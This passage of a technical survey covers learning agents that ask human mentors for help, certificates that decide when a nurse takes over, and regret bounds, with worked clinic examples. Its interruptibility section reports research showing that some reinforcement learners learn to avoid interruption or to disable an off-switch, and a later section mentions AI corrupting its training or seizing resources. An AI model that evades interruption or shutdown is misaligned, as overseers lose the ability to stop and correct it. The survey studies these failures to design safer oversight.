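Over T rounds, regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). This regret compares the agent with the optimal policy from the start of the run, so it includes the full loss from a trap. For a million rounds, these rates give an average regret of 0.03 per round and 32 delegations.

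The constants are much less favourable. Kosoy's bound on the average regret is proportional to

( N⁶ · ln N · (1/q + A) · (t + 1) / T )^(1/4)

where q is the minimum probability that the mentor acts optimally, A is the number of actions and t measures the cost of recoverable errors. With ten hypotheses, q = 0.1, four actions and t = 0, this expression is 2.4 after a million rounds, although the average regret cannot exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 only after about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds. The operator also has to fix the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's parameters depend on it.

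The conditions on the mentor are strict too. In an earlier version of the work, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) concedes that a related condition is unrealistic for humans. It assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, so the result does not suit an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people cannot prevent. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kosoy has a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone.

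In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result applies only where the agent can return to every state, because the proof discards states that the agent cannot reach from the start. This objection seems mistaken, because an agent can reach a trap from the start without being able to return, and discarding unreachable states does not remove such traps.

### Maximising the chance of survival

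A finite list of hypotheses about a finite set of states is a poor description of a clinic that never sees the same patient twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states but begin with a simpler goal, which is to avoid catastrophe without trying to earn reward. Let μ_t be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The agent maximises the product

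μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T

which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Multiplication makes this a much stricter goal than a high average. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has an excellent average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is 0.005%. Regret of order √T, which is good by ordinary standards, would allow about 1,000 expected catastrophes in a million rounds. Here the total number expected beyond the mentor's has to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

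The agent never observes μ_t, because it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who names the best action for the current state. It also relies on the assumption that similar states carry similar risks.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero in the worst case, even though some policy is perfectly safe. In their worst case, each state is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Both are safe at the borders, so the safe action can change from section to section without a jump in risk. The agent therefore can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

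Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 90% of the sections remain unexplored, and the agent picks the wrong action in about half of those. If the risk can change by at most 1 over the whole range, a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal. Over the million rounds, the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

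### Mentors whose policy the agent can learn

This construction requires a mentor whose policy has 10,000 unrelated parts. Real mentors may follow simpler rules. The usual measure of complexity for a class of policies with two actions is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains every combination of actions. If the mentor refers every patient whose temperature is above some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold refers the cooler of two patients but not the hotter one.

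Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives a more general version, in which the agent does the following in each round:

1. A learning algorithm predicts which action the mentor would take.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states it has asked about before and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is further away than a set distance r, the agent asks and follows the answer.
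3. Otherwise, the agent takes the predicted action. It still asks in a small random share of rounds to train the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm makes few wrong predictions because the policy class contains the mentor's policy. A wrong prediction also does little damage, because the agent acts on it only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar state, meaning one within distance r. The added risk is at most L·r, where L limits how much worse the action can become per unit of distance.

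Suppose one number describes each state, T is a million and L is 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the theorem sets r to 0.001, and the agent asks for help in about 32,000 randomly chosen rounds. It then makes about 32 wrong predictions. Each adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the expected number of catastrophes is at most about 0.03 higher than the mentor's. Unfamiliar states lead to only about 1,000 more questions.

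The theorem also requires either some randomness in which state comes next or a stricter condition on the class of policies. Otherwise, an adversary could keep sending patients whose temperatures are close to the threshold, where the agent's predictions are least reliable.

### From survival to reward

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues derive a guarantee on reward through a chain of reductions, proofs that turn an algorithm for one problem into one for a harder problem. They start with a learner that sees the mentor's action in every round. If it sees the action in only a random share of rounds, its regret bound grows as that share shrinks. Adding the distance check produces an agent that avoids catastrophe.

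The last reduction keeps the same algorithm and shows that an agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns almost as much reward as the mentor in environments with traps. The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. An irreversible error can affect every later round, so the total regret is at most about T times the regret for catastrophes. In the example, a regret for catastrophes of about 0.03 over a million rounds gives a bound of about 32,000 on the total regret.

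In this comparison, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, so regret includes the lasting losses from past errors.

When n numbers describe each state, regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step are of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its rates are for rewards between 0 and 1.

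| Numbers per state (n) | Exponent of T | Average regret at T = 10⁶ | Rounds needed for an average of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 10⁶² |

The average regret is also roughly the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. With ten numbers per state and a million patients, the agent would ask about more than half of them, and the bound would still allow it to lose half of the available reward, because the number of questions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records of earlier decisions could remove the need to cover the space with live questions.

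Plaut and colleagues describe their result as the first of its kind for infinitely many states. Kosoy's bound needs a finite set of states, but her agent can approach the optimal reward even if the mentor is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it is guaranteed only to match the mentor.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

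*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to an infinite list of world-models, which must include the true one. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. This method requires neither a finite set of states nor a measure of similarity.

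To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the expected reward from following the mentor. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first.

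The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the loss of all patient records. For each event of limited complexity, the agent's list of models includes a copy of the true model, changed so that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, the data fit both models equally well, so the copy never loses probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks for help, even if nobody has described the event to it in advance.

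The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the copy's probability as a fraction of w. If both are 0.01, keeping the risk below 5% requires β = 0.999995. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w, but it leaves c unchanged. If the agent's initial beliefs halve a model's probability for every extra bit of description, an event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c of about 10⁻³⁰. The protection is therefore much stronger for simple events than for complicated ones. It also applies to useful events, so a very pessimistic agent would rarely be the first to try a better treatment.

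Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal because its calculations are intractable for all but very simple classes of models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that cannot ask for help but can abstain. In each round, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or does nothing, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to earn a positive reward on one typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows with the distance from that input.

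An agent that follows the policy in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But caution doesn't always help. Suppose L = 1, T is a million, and every input is at a distance of T. The policy might earn 1 on every input or lose almost a million on each. Trying it once could lose nearly a million, while never trying it could forgo a million. If both cases are equally likely, the agent expects to lose about half a million whether or not it tries the policy, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

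Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It abstains whenever the distance exceeds about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the remaining inputs into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that the policy's average reward there is negative. With L = 1, one trial can then lose at most about 14, which is tolerable over a million rounds.

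Regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1)

plus up to 1 for every input beyond the limit. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term alone is 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 million, so the bound is uninformative until about 25 million rounds.

The model also contains no traps, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single error in it becomes tolerable if the run is long enough. And doing nothing has to be safe, which it isn't when a triage assistant ignores a heart attack and no nurse is there to take over.

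### What a mentor and a similarity measure have to do

The mentor's own errors affect these guarantees differently. Plaut and colleagues measure an agent's regret only against the mentor. A mentor whose policy is fatal for one patient in 10,000 would cause about 100 deaths among a million patients, and an agent that copied this policy perfectly would cause as many and have zero regret.

In delegative reinforcement learning, one slip by the mentor can make the agent less safe than the mentor. Every hypothesis on the agent's list assumes that the mentor never risks entering a trap. If a tired nurse acting as mentor once uses a command that might delete the records, and the records survive, the agent discards the true hypothesis, under which the command is dangerous, and may later use the command itself.

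A mentor can be safe to copy without being able to spot danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that mentors may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are too complex and unfamiliar. If the agent proposed one, the mentor might not recognise the risk. In that case, asking a nurse what she would do is safer than asking her to approve the assistant's plan. Where the mentor can reliably recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer to give the mentor a veto, since this interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

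The mentor's answer also has to arrive before the agent acts. The race car in the SOOPER experiment needed a steering command every 17 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to answer. An agent in that position needs a safe way to wait. It also has to ask while it can still avoid the trap, and that chance may end well before any harm is visible.

The mentor must also stay available for a long time, because the 2025 paper's algorithm spreads its random questions evenly over the run. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds throughout. The share is smaller only if the operator plans a longer run or periodically restarts the algorithm with a longer horizon.

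The similarity measure is probably the weakest part. The agent does not need to know L, but it must measure distances to earlier states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. They also note that without the link between similarity and risk, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a simple class of mentor policies.

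Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. The clinic would have the same problem if its records left out a drug that makes a standard treatment dangerous. A patient taking the drug would look familiar to the assistant, so it would have no reason to ask for help.

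## Using a bound to decide when a human steps in

A mentor helps only if the agent asks, but policy certificates let the clinic decide when a human steps in. Steier recommends deploying an agent only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance. To apply this advice, the clinic has to choose which quantity to bound, where to set the threshold and what happens when the bound fails to meet it. These choices depend on how harmful each kind of error is.

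### Setting the threshold

When the gate is closed, a human expert could choose the policy for that episode, as Dann and colleagues suggest for health care. For automated customer service, they suggest that the company charge less when it can't guarantee quality. The clinic could also have a nurse review each of the assistant's decisions, or use a frozen version of the assistant that has passed a test.

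Suppose a nurse who takes over achieves a return of 3.6, and the clinic values her time at 0.4 per patient. Calling her is worthwhile if the assistant's return is below 3.2. The certificate bounds the assistant's return between 3.1 and 4.0. If the clinic runs the assistant, it loses at most 0.1 compared with calling the nurse. If it calls her, it may lose up to 0.8, because the assistant might have achieved 4.0.

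A clinic that considers both errors equally bad would run the assistant here. One that considers a missed intervention ten times as bad as a needless one would call the nurse, because 10 × 0.1 = 1 is greater than 0.8. The strictest gate lets the assistant run only if the lower end of the certificate is at least 3.2. As long as the certificates are valid, this gate never lets through a policy with a return below 3.2. If the certificates are loose, though, the clinic calls the nurse for many patients whom the assistant would have treated well.

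### Return or optimality gap

A gate can use either the lower end of the return certificate or the optimality certificate. Dann and colleagues mention intervening in medicine based on a minimum treatment outcome, and using optimality certificates in finance to assess the potential loss while learning a trading strategy. The two gates can give different results for the same patient. In the table, the return gate requires a lower end of at least 3.2, and the gap gate requires a gap of at most 0.5.

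| Patient | Return certificate | Largest possible gap | Return gate | Gap gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 4.2 to 4.9 | 0.7 | Open | Closed |
| Several chronic illnesses | 2.0 to 2.2 | 0.2 | Closed | Open |

The assistant will do well enough with the ankle, although a better policy may exist. For the second patient, its return is already close to the best possible, but the best possible return is poor.

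A nurse limited to the assistant's four actions and the information in its records could add at most 0.2 to the second patient's return, because the best possible return covers only policies with those same limits. If she can also examine the patient or call an ambulance, she might do much better, but the gap certificate doesn't measure that. The return gate is therefore the safer choice when the human has options that the agent lacks, though the gap gate is better at showing where more learning could still help.

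### How many alarms to expect

A mistake-type IPOC bound also limits how often the gap gate closes. At a threshold of 0.5, ORLC's rate for the ten-state clinic allows about 104,000 alarms in total, ignoring constants and logarithms, no matter how many patients arrive. A cumulative bound is weaker. If the certificates add up to at most F(T) over T episodes, at most F(T)/0.5 of them can exceed 0.5. When F(T) grows like √T, alarms may never stop, but the share of patients who trigger one shrinks over time.

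For the return gate, a similar limit exists only if the threshold is achievable. Write ρ* for the best possible return, τ for the threshold and ε_k for the width of the certificate. The upper end of a valid certificate from ORLC is at least ρ*, so

lower end ≥ ρ* − ε_k

The gate can therefore close only if ε_k is greater than ρ* − τ. If ρ* = 4.0 and τ = 3.2, ε_k must be above 0.8, and the rate allows about 64,000 alarms. If ρ* = 3.3, the rate allows about 600,000. If ρ* = 3.1, the gate never opens, even for a perfect policy.

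Most of these alarms come early, when nearly all certificates are wide, so the clinic would have to staff its first months as if it had no assistant.

These limits also depend on the last step of ORLC, where the agent runs the policy it has just certified. A wide certificate means the policy is likely to visit states and actions with little data, so running it provides the missing data. The limits still hold if an alarm only lowers the price or has a nurse watch, but they may fail if the nurse takes over.

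### A gate that never opens

Dann and colleagues' theorem does not cover takeover. The following derivation uses their definitions to show what can go wrong.

Suppose there is one state and one decision per patient, with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A earns 0.6 on average, and action B would earn 0.9, but nobody has tried B. The gate lets the agent decide only if the optimality certificate is at most 0.3. Otherwise a nurse decides, and she always picks A.

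1. The interval for B runs from 0 to 1, because there are no data on it. At first the interval for A is wide too, so the gate is closed whichever action the assistant proposes.
2. The nurse's choices narrow the interval for A until its upper end falls below 1. From then on, the optimistic assistant proposes B.
3. The certificate for B has a width of 1, which exceeds 0.3. The gate stays closed, and the nurse picks A.
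4. This adds an observation of A and none of B. Before the next patient, the interval for B still runs from 0 to 1, so step 3 repeats forever.

All the certificates remain valid, since the true average of B lies between 0 and 1, but the limit on the number of alarms no longer holds. For one state, two actions and one step, ORLC's rate gives about 29 alarms at a threshold of 0.3, ignoring constants. When the nurse takes over at each alarm, a million patients produce a million alarms. The clinic pays for the nurse every time and also gives up 0.3 per patient by never using B.

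A few early trials may not prevent this. After 20 trials of B with an average of 0.5, the 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0.20 to 0.80. Its upper end is above A's average of 0.6 and its width is above 0.3, so the assistant keeps proposing B and the nurse keeps overruling it.

The same thing can happen in longer episodes. The nurse's episodes improve the model in the states she visits, but not for the actions she avoids. Steier advises collecting more data when a certificate remains large, but here the gate prevents the agent from collecting data on those actions.

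### Getting the missing data

Whenever the gate is closed, the clinic could run the policy with the highest lower bound, which here is A. The nurse would not have to step in, but the clinic would not learn whether B is better. A's return certificate would narrow around 0.6, so a return gate with a threshold of 0.5 would open. Because B remains untested, the best possible reward could still be as high as 1. The gap certificate would therefore stay at about 0.4, and the gap gate would stay closed.

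A contained trial provides the data while limiting the lost reward. Narrowing the interval for B to a width of 0.3 at 95% confidence takes 82 patients, if the clinic fixes that number in advance. Even if B earned nothing, the clinic would lose at most 82 × 0.6 = 49 points of reward. If B earns 0.9, the clinic gains that much within the next 164 patients. The nurse can stand by during the trial and step in if a patient gets worse. But if the clinic includes only low-risk patients, the result applies only to them, and the gate should stay closed for chest pain.

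The gate could also open at random, for example by letting the assistant proceed with the n-th patient with probability 1/√n. The assistant would then try B about 82 times in the first 1,700 patients and about 2,000 times in the first million. This requires no separate trial, but it exposes patients to B regardless of their condition.

Finally, the nurse could try B herself. This works if B has the same effect when she does it and she doesn't choose patients based on signs missing from the records. Suppose B averages 0.9 for half the patients and 0.3 for the other half, and the nurse can tell them apart but the assistant can't. If she uses B only where it works, 82 trials give an interval from 0.75 to 1. The true average over all patients is 0.6, so the certificate is false. Choosing patients at random avoids this error.

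### What the agent learns from being interrupted

Interventions can also distort what an agent learns about the actions it does take. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted it to fetch boxes and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

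Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an action towards

reward + γ · (value of the best next action)

where γ is a discount factor for later rewards. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes. If a person forces that action, Sarsa's estimates include the effect of the interruption, while Q-learning's do not.

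Orseau and Armstrong construct a small environment to show the difference. With γ = 0.5, one course of action earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2 without interruptions, but it passes through a state where a person may force the agent to take an action that earns 0. The other avoids that state and earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. If interruptions occur there at least half the time, the first course is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the second and avoid the state where people can interrupt it.

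Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. When a person forces an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. They prove that both Q-learning and this modified Sarsa eventually learn to act as if no one will ever interrupt them again. The proof assumes a finite environment in which every state remains reachable, which rules out traps. It also requires that the probability of an interruption approach 1 slowly, if at all. They warn that always interrupting an agent in some situations can prevent it from finding the best policy, as happened with action B.

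*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other cases where the executed action differs from the chosen one. It finds that some common algorithms ignore the changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that covers this work, distinguishes two versions of Sarsa. The version that learns from the chosen action ignores the overrides, while the version that learns from the executed action tries to disable the off-switch. Safety can therefore depend on whether the training log contains the chosen or the executed action.

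Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe to interrupt. Cursor uses one of these methods, policy gradient, to train its Tab model.

### Overriding only when it helps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) takes the opposite approach and trains the agent to avoid interventions. Its algorithm, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the start of the episode. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. It then subtracts the probability of ending in one if the backup policy takes over immediately. If the difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

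Suppose a patient has a 2% risk of serious harm under the backup policy and a 5% risk if the assistant first takes its proposed action. The advantage is 0.03, which exceeds the threshold η = 0.01, so SAILR overrides the assistant. Another patient has a 60% risk either way. The advantage is zero, so SAILR lets the assistant continue. A gate based only on total risk would override the assistant here, although the backup policy would not lower the risk.

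During training, the agent's episode ends at the first override with a reward of −1. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent on this altered task. In the theory, whenever SAILR overrides an action, it would have allowed a different action in the same state, so the best policy for the altered task never triggers an override. Developers can therefore remove the safeguard after training. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods.

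If training finds a policy within ε of the best one for the altered task, its shortfall in the real task, compared with any other policy π*, is at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is, roughly, the probability that SAILR would override π* at some point. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If P is 5% for the best policy, the first term is 10, a tenth of the scale. The risk of harm may also exceed the backup policy's estimated risk by up to η/(1 − γ) + ε, even if the estimates are suitably cautious. The threshold η = 0.01 would permit any risk at all, and η = 0.001 would still permit an extra 10 percentage points.

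The penalty makes sense when an override reflects real danger. If the clinic overrode B because nobody had tried it, the penalty would teach the assistant to avoid B without evidence against it. P would be close to 1 for the policy that always uses B, and the guarantee would be uninformative. Wagener and colleagues suggest refining the intervention rule with new data, but this helps only if the data include the untried actions.

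### Learning who should be in control

An operator can treat the choice between human and machine as a learning problem instead of setting a threshold. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm called UCRL2-MC, which gives control to one member of the team at every step. It minimises the sum of the penalties for damage done in the environment, for human control and for each switch. The algorithm estimates how each member behaves and how the environment responds, then plans optimistically, as UCBVI does.

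With D team members, S states, A actions and L steps per episode, regret over T steps is of order

L·√(ASDT) + L·S·√(AT)

For the clinic with one nurse and one assistant, a million patients amount to five million steps. The bound for UCRL2-MC is then about 324,000, or 0.32 per patient, ignoring constants and logarithms. An older general-purpose algorithm, UCRL2, has a bound of about 158,000 for the same clinic. However, UCRL2-MC lets several teams share what they learn about the environment, which helps when there are many states.

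In a simulated driving task, the machine had learned to drive on empty roads, and a simulated human drove better in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 episodes, the algorithm learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human in traffic. The regret from using either driver alone grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the algorithm's regret grew more slowly.

This method lets an untested machine take control by making optimistic assumptions about its performance, so it does not get stuck like the clinic's gate. For the same reason, it is unsuitable as a safety gate without further limits. The theorem assumes that each team member behaves the same way in every episode, so it does not cover an assistant that keeps learning or a nurse who gets tired. Balazadeh and colleagues note that every handover adds to a person's mental load, which the penalty for switching can represent. They leave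 differences in reaction time to future work.

### Certifying the human and the machine together

So far the nurse has always achieved a return of 3.6 or picked a safe action. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a gate can work as designed without making the whole system reliable. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a test for the combination. An agent finishes a case and states its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the organisation accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The reliability of the combined system is

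R = c · a + (1 − c) · a_h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy on those cases, and a_h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. If the clinic accepts 70% of cases with 80% accuracy and its nurses get 95% of the others right, R is 84.5%.

The READY framework uses one set of cases to select the rule that needs the least human review, then freezes it. It then tests the rule on new cases and requires a lower confidence bound on R, not just the average, to meet the target. With 400 new cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require an observed reliability about 6 percentage points above the target.

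The study compares 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. One audit question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. A target of 76% still permits errors in almost a quarter of cases. To qualify at that target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ this much if one is better at expressing low confidence when it is wrong.

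If no one has measured the reviewers' accuracy, READY treats it as an assumption and calculates the lowest value at which the system would still qualify. For the clinic, a target of 80% requires

a_h ≥ (0.80 − 0.70 × 0.80)/0.30 = 0.80

before any allowance for sampling error. The clinic can check this figure against its nurses' record, but it should use the right cases. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases sent for review may be harder than average. A change to the review rule after the test also requires a new set of cases. For an agent that keeps learning, each update raises the same problem.

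### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there are signs that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%.

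This kind of error is damaging because a gate sends reviewers the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the assistant is wrong in half of the cases that go to review. A nurse who sees its answer makes the right decision in 95% of cases when the assistant is right, but in only 50% when it is wrong. Her accuracy on the reviewed cases is then 72.5%, below the required 80%. The clinic could ask for her judgement before showing her the assistant's answer, though this takes more of her time.

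Workload matters too. If 100 patients come each day and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing 30% of them takes five hours. A gate that sends 60% would need ten hours, and a single nurse would have to rush. Frequent false alarms, like those in Dann and colleagues' simulation, probably make her rush more, because she learns that most alarms are harmless. Once alarms become rare, she may lack the practice to handle them well.

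### Using answers from an expert who is often wrong

An inaccurate expert can still be useful if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns to correct an expert's answers while it learns when to ask for them. Suppose a nurse rates urgency 2 points too high on average, with random errors that have a variance of 1. Her mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. If the assistant's own error is 3 and consulting her adds a penalty of 0.5, a system that uses her answer unchanged would not ask. After it subtracts 2 from her ratings, the error is 1 and the total with the penalty is 1.5, so asking is worthwhile.

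The system starts without knowing the right correction, so its early corrected answers are poor and make the expert look worse than she is. If it then stops consulting her, it can't improve the correction and can get stuck for lack of data, as the clinic's gate can. The algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, includes an allowance for corrections it is still learning and favours experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good. Its regret against the best choice of expert and correction within a fixed class is of order √T · ln(T + 1). On four test streams, the version that allowed cubic corrections had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged.

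These results need conditions that a clinic may not meet. The system must learn the true outcome in every round, and consulting the expert must not change that outcome. These conditions are reasonable for a weather forecast, but in a clinic a nurse's answer may change the treatment, and then nobody finds out what would have happened without her answer. The theorem also assumes that a fixed model describes the best correction. A nurse would violate this assumption if she changed her habits, perhaps because she learned how the system adjusts her ratings.

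### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems but sets no numerical bound on their performance. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops.

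According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), these high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Testing each update fits this format well. An assistant that changes after every patient would need a plan whose tests run automatically and remain valid for every version.

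## What these guarantees say about alignment

Even tests that stay valid for every version of the assistant only check it against a written goal. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves actually want. Some researchers see regret bounds as part of the solution, because an agent that keeps learning can correct itself when it meets something new.

### Christiano's argument

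Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sets out the idea in *Online guarantees and AI control*. He judges a learner against a comparison class, which might contain every strategy that a living person could carry out, or every linear classifier. A batch guarantee promises that the learner will do almost as well as the best member of the class on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. An online guarantee promises this for the learner's total performance over any sequence of cases. Christiano prefers the online kind because cases in real use rarely follow the training distribution. His argument runs as follows:

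1. The agent keeps training on the cases it meets in use.
2. Over any sequence of cases, its total loss is at most a limited amount above that of the best member of the class.
3. Some member of the class does well on all these cases, including those that arrive after a change.
4. A change in the inputs can therefore cause only a limited number of errors before the agent adapts.

A simple voting scheme shows how this can work. Suppose the clinic has a billion candidate rules for deciding whether a patient is urgent, and one of them is always right. For each patient, the assistant follows the majority of the rules that have never been wrong, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. It can make at most 29 mistakes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves less than one. If the clinic treats 100,000 adults and then starts to see infants, the limit is still 29 across both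 groups, as long as the perfect rule is also right about infants.

The scheme requires the clinic to find out the right answer for every patient, so that it can check rules it did not follow. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If the clinic sees only the result of what it did, it may have to try the rules one by one, and regret can grow in proportion to their number.

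The guarantee also holds only while the assistant keeps learning. If the clinic stops the learning after the last adult patient, the assistant may misjudge every infant it sees afterward. Continued learning made the clinic's old test results obsolete, but it also limits the errors under this guarantee.

### When no single decision matters much

Twenty-nine mistakes are too many if one of them deletes the clinic's records. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* therefore considers only situations in which a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm. People must have time to collect new data and retrain the system before its bad decisions add up to serious harm, and the system must not be able to corrupt its training or seize resources quickly.

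He makes this precise by valuing each decision as if the AI were aligned from then on. Suppose aligned decisions for three patients would earn a total of 12. After the assistant's first decision, the highest total that aligned decisions could still reach is 11.8. It stays at 11.8 after the second decision and falls to 11.3 after the third. The three decisions therefore lose 0.2, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the total shortfall of 0.7.

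Let m be the most that one decision can cost in this sense, and let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given one. Christiano's goal is a total within order

m · k · √T

of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions. The table applies this to a million decisions, each worth between 0 and 1, so that the total at stake is a million. It ignores constants.

| Situation | m | k | m · k · √T |
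|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, immediate updates | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Separate decisions, updates after every 100 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| One decision can spoil 1,000 later ones, immediate updates | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| One decision can delete all records, immediate updates | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The bound is useful in the first two rows and empty in the others.

Christiano argues that if one could compute the true value of every decision, ordinary online training would reach this goal for convex loss functions, which have no misleading local minima. The main remaining difficulty would be finding a good training objective. He uses the low-stakes case to isolate that difficulty, but he does not consider it harmless. Even when every big change has to happen in thousands of small steps, things can go badly wrong if people do not understand the steps.

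### A good score against the wrong alternatives

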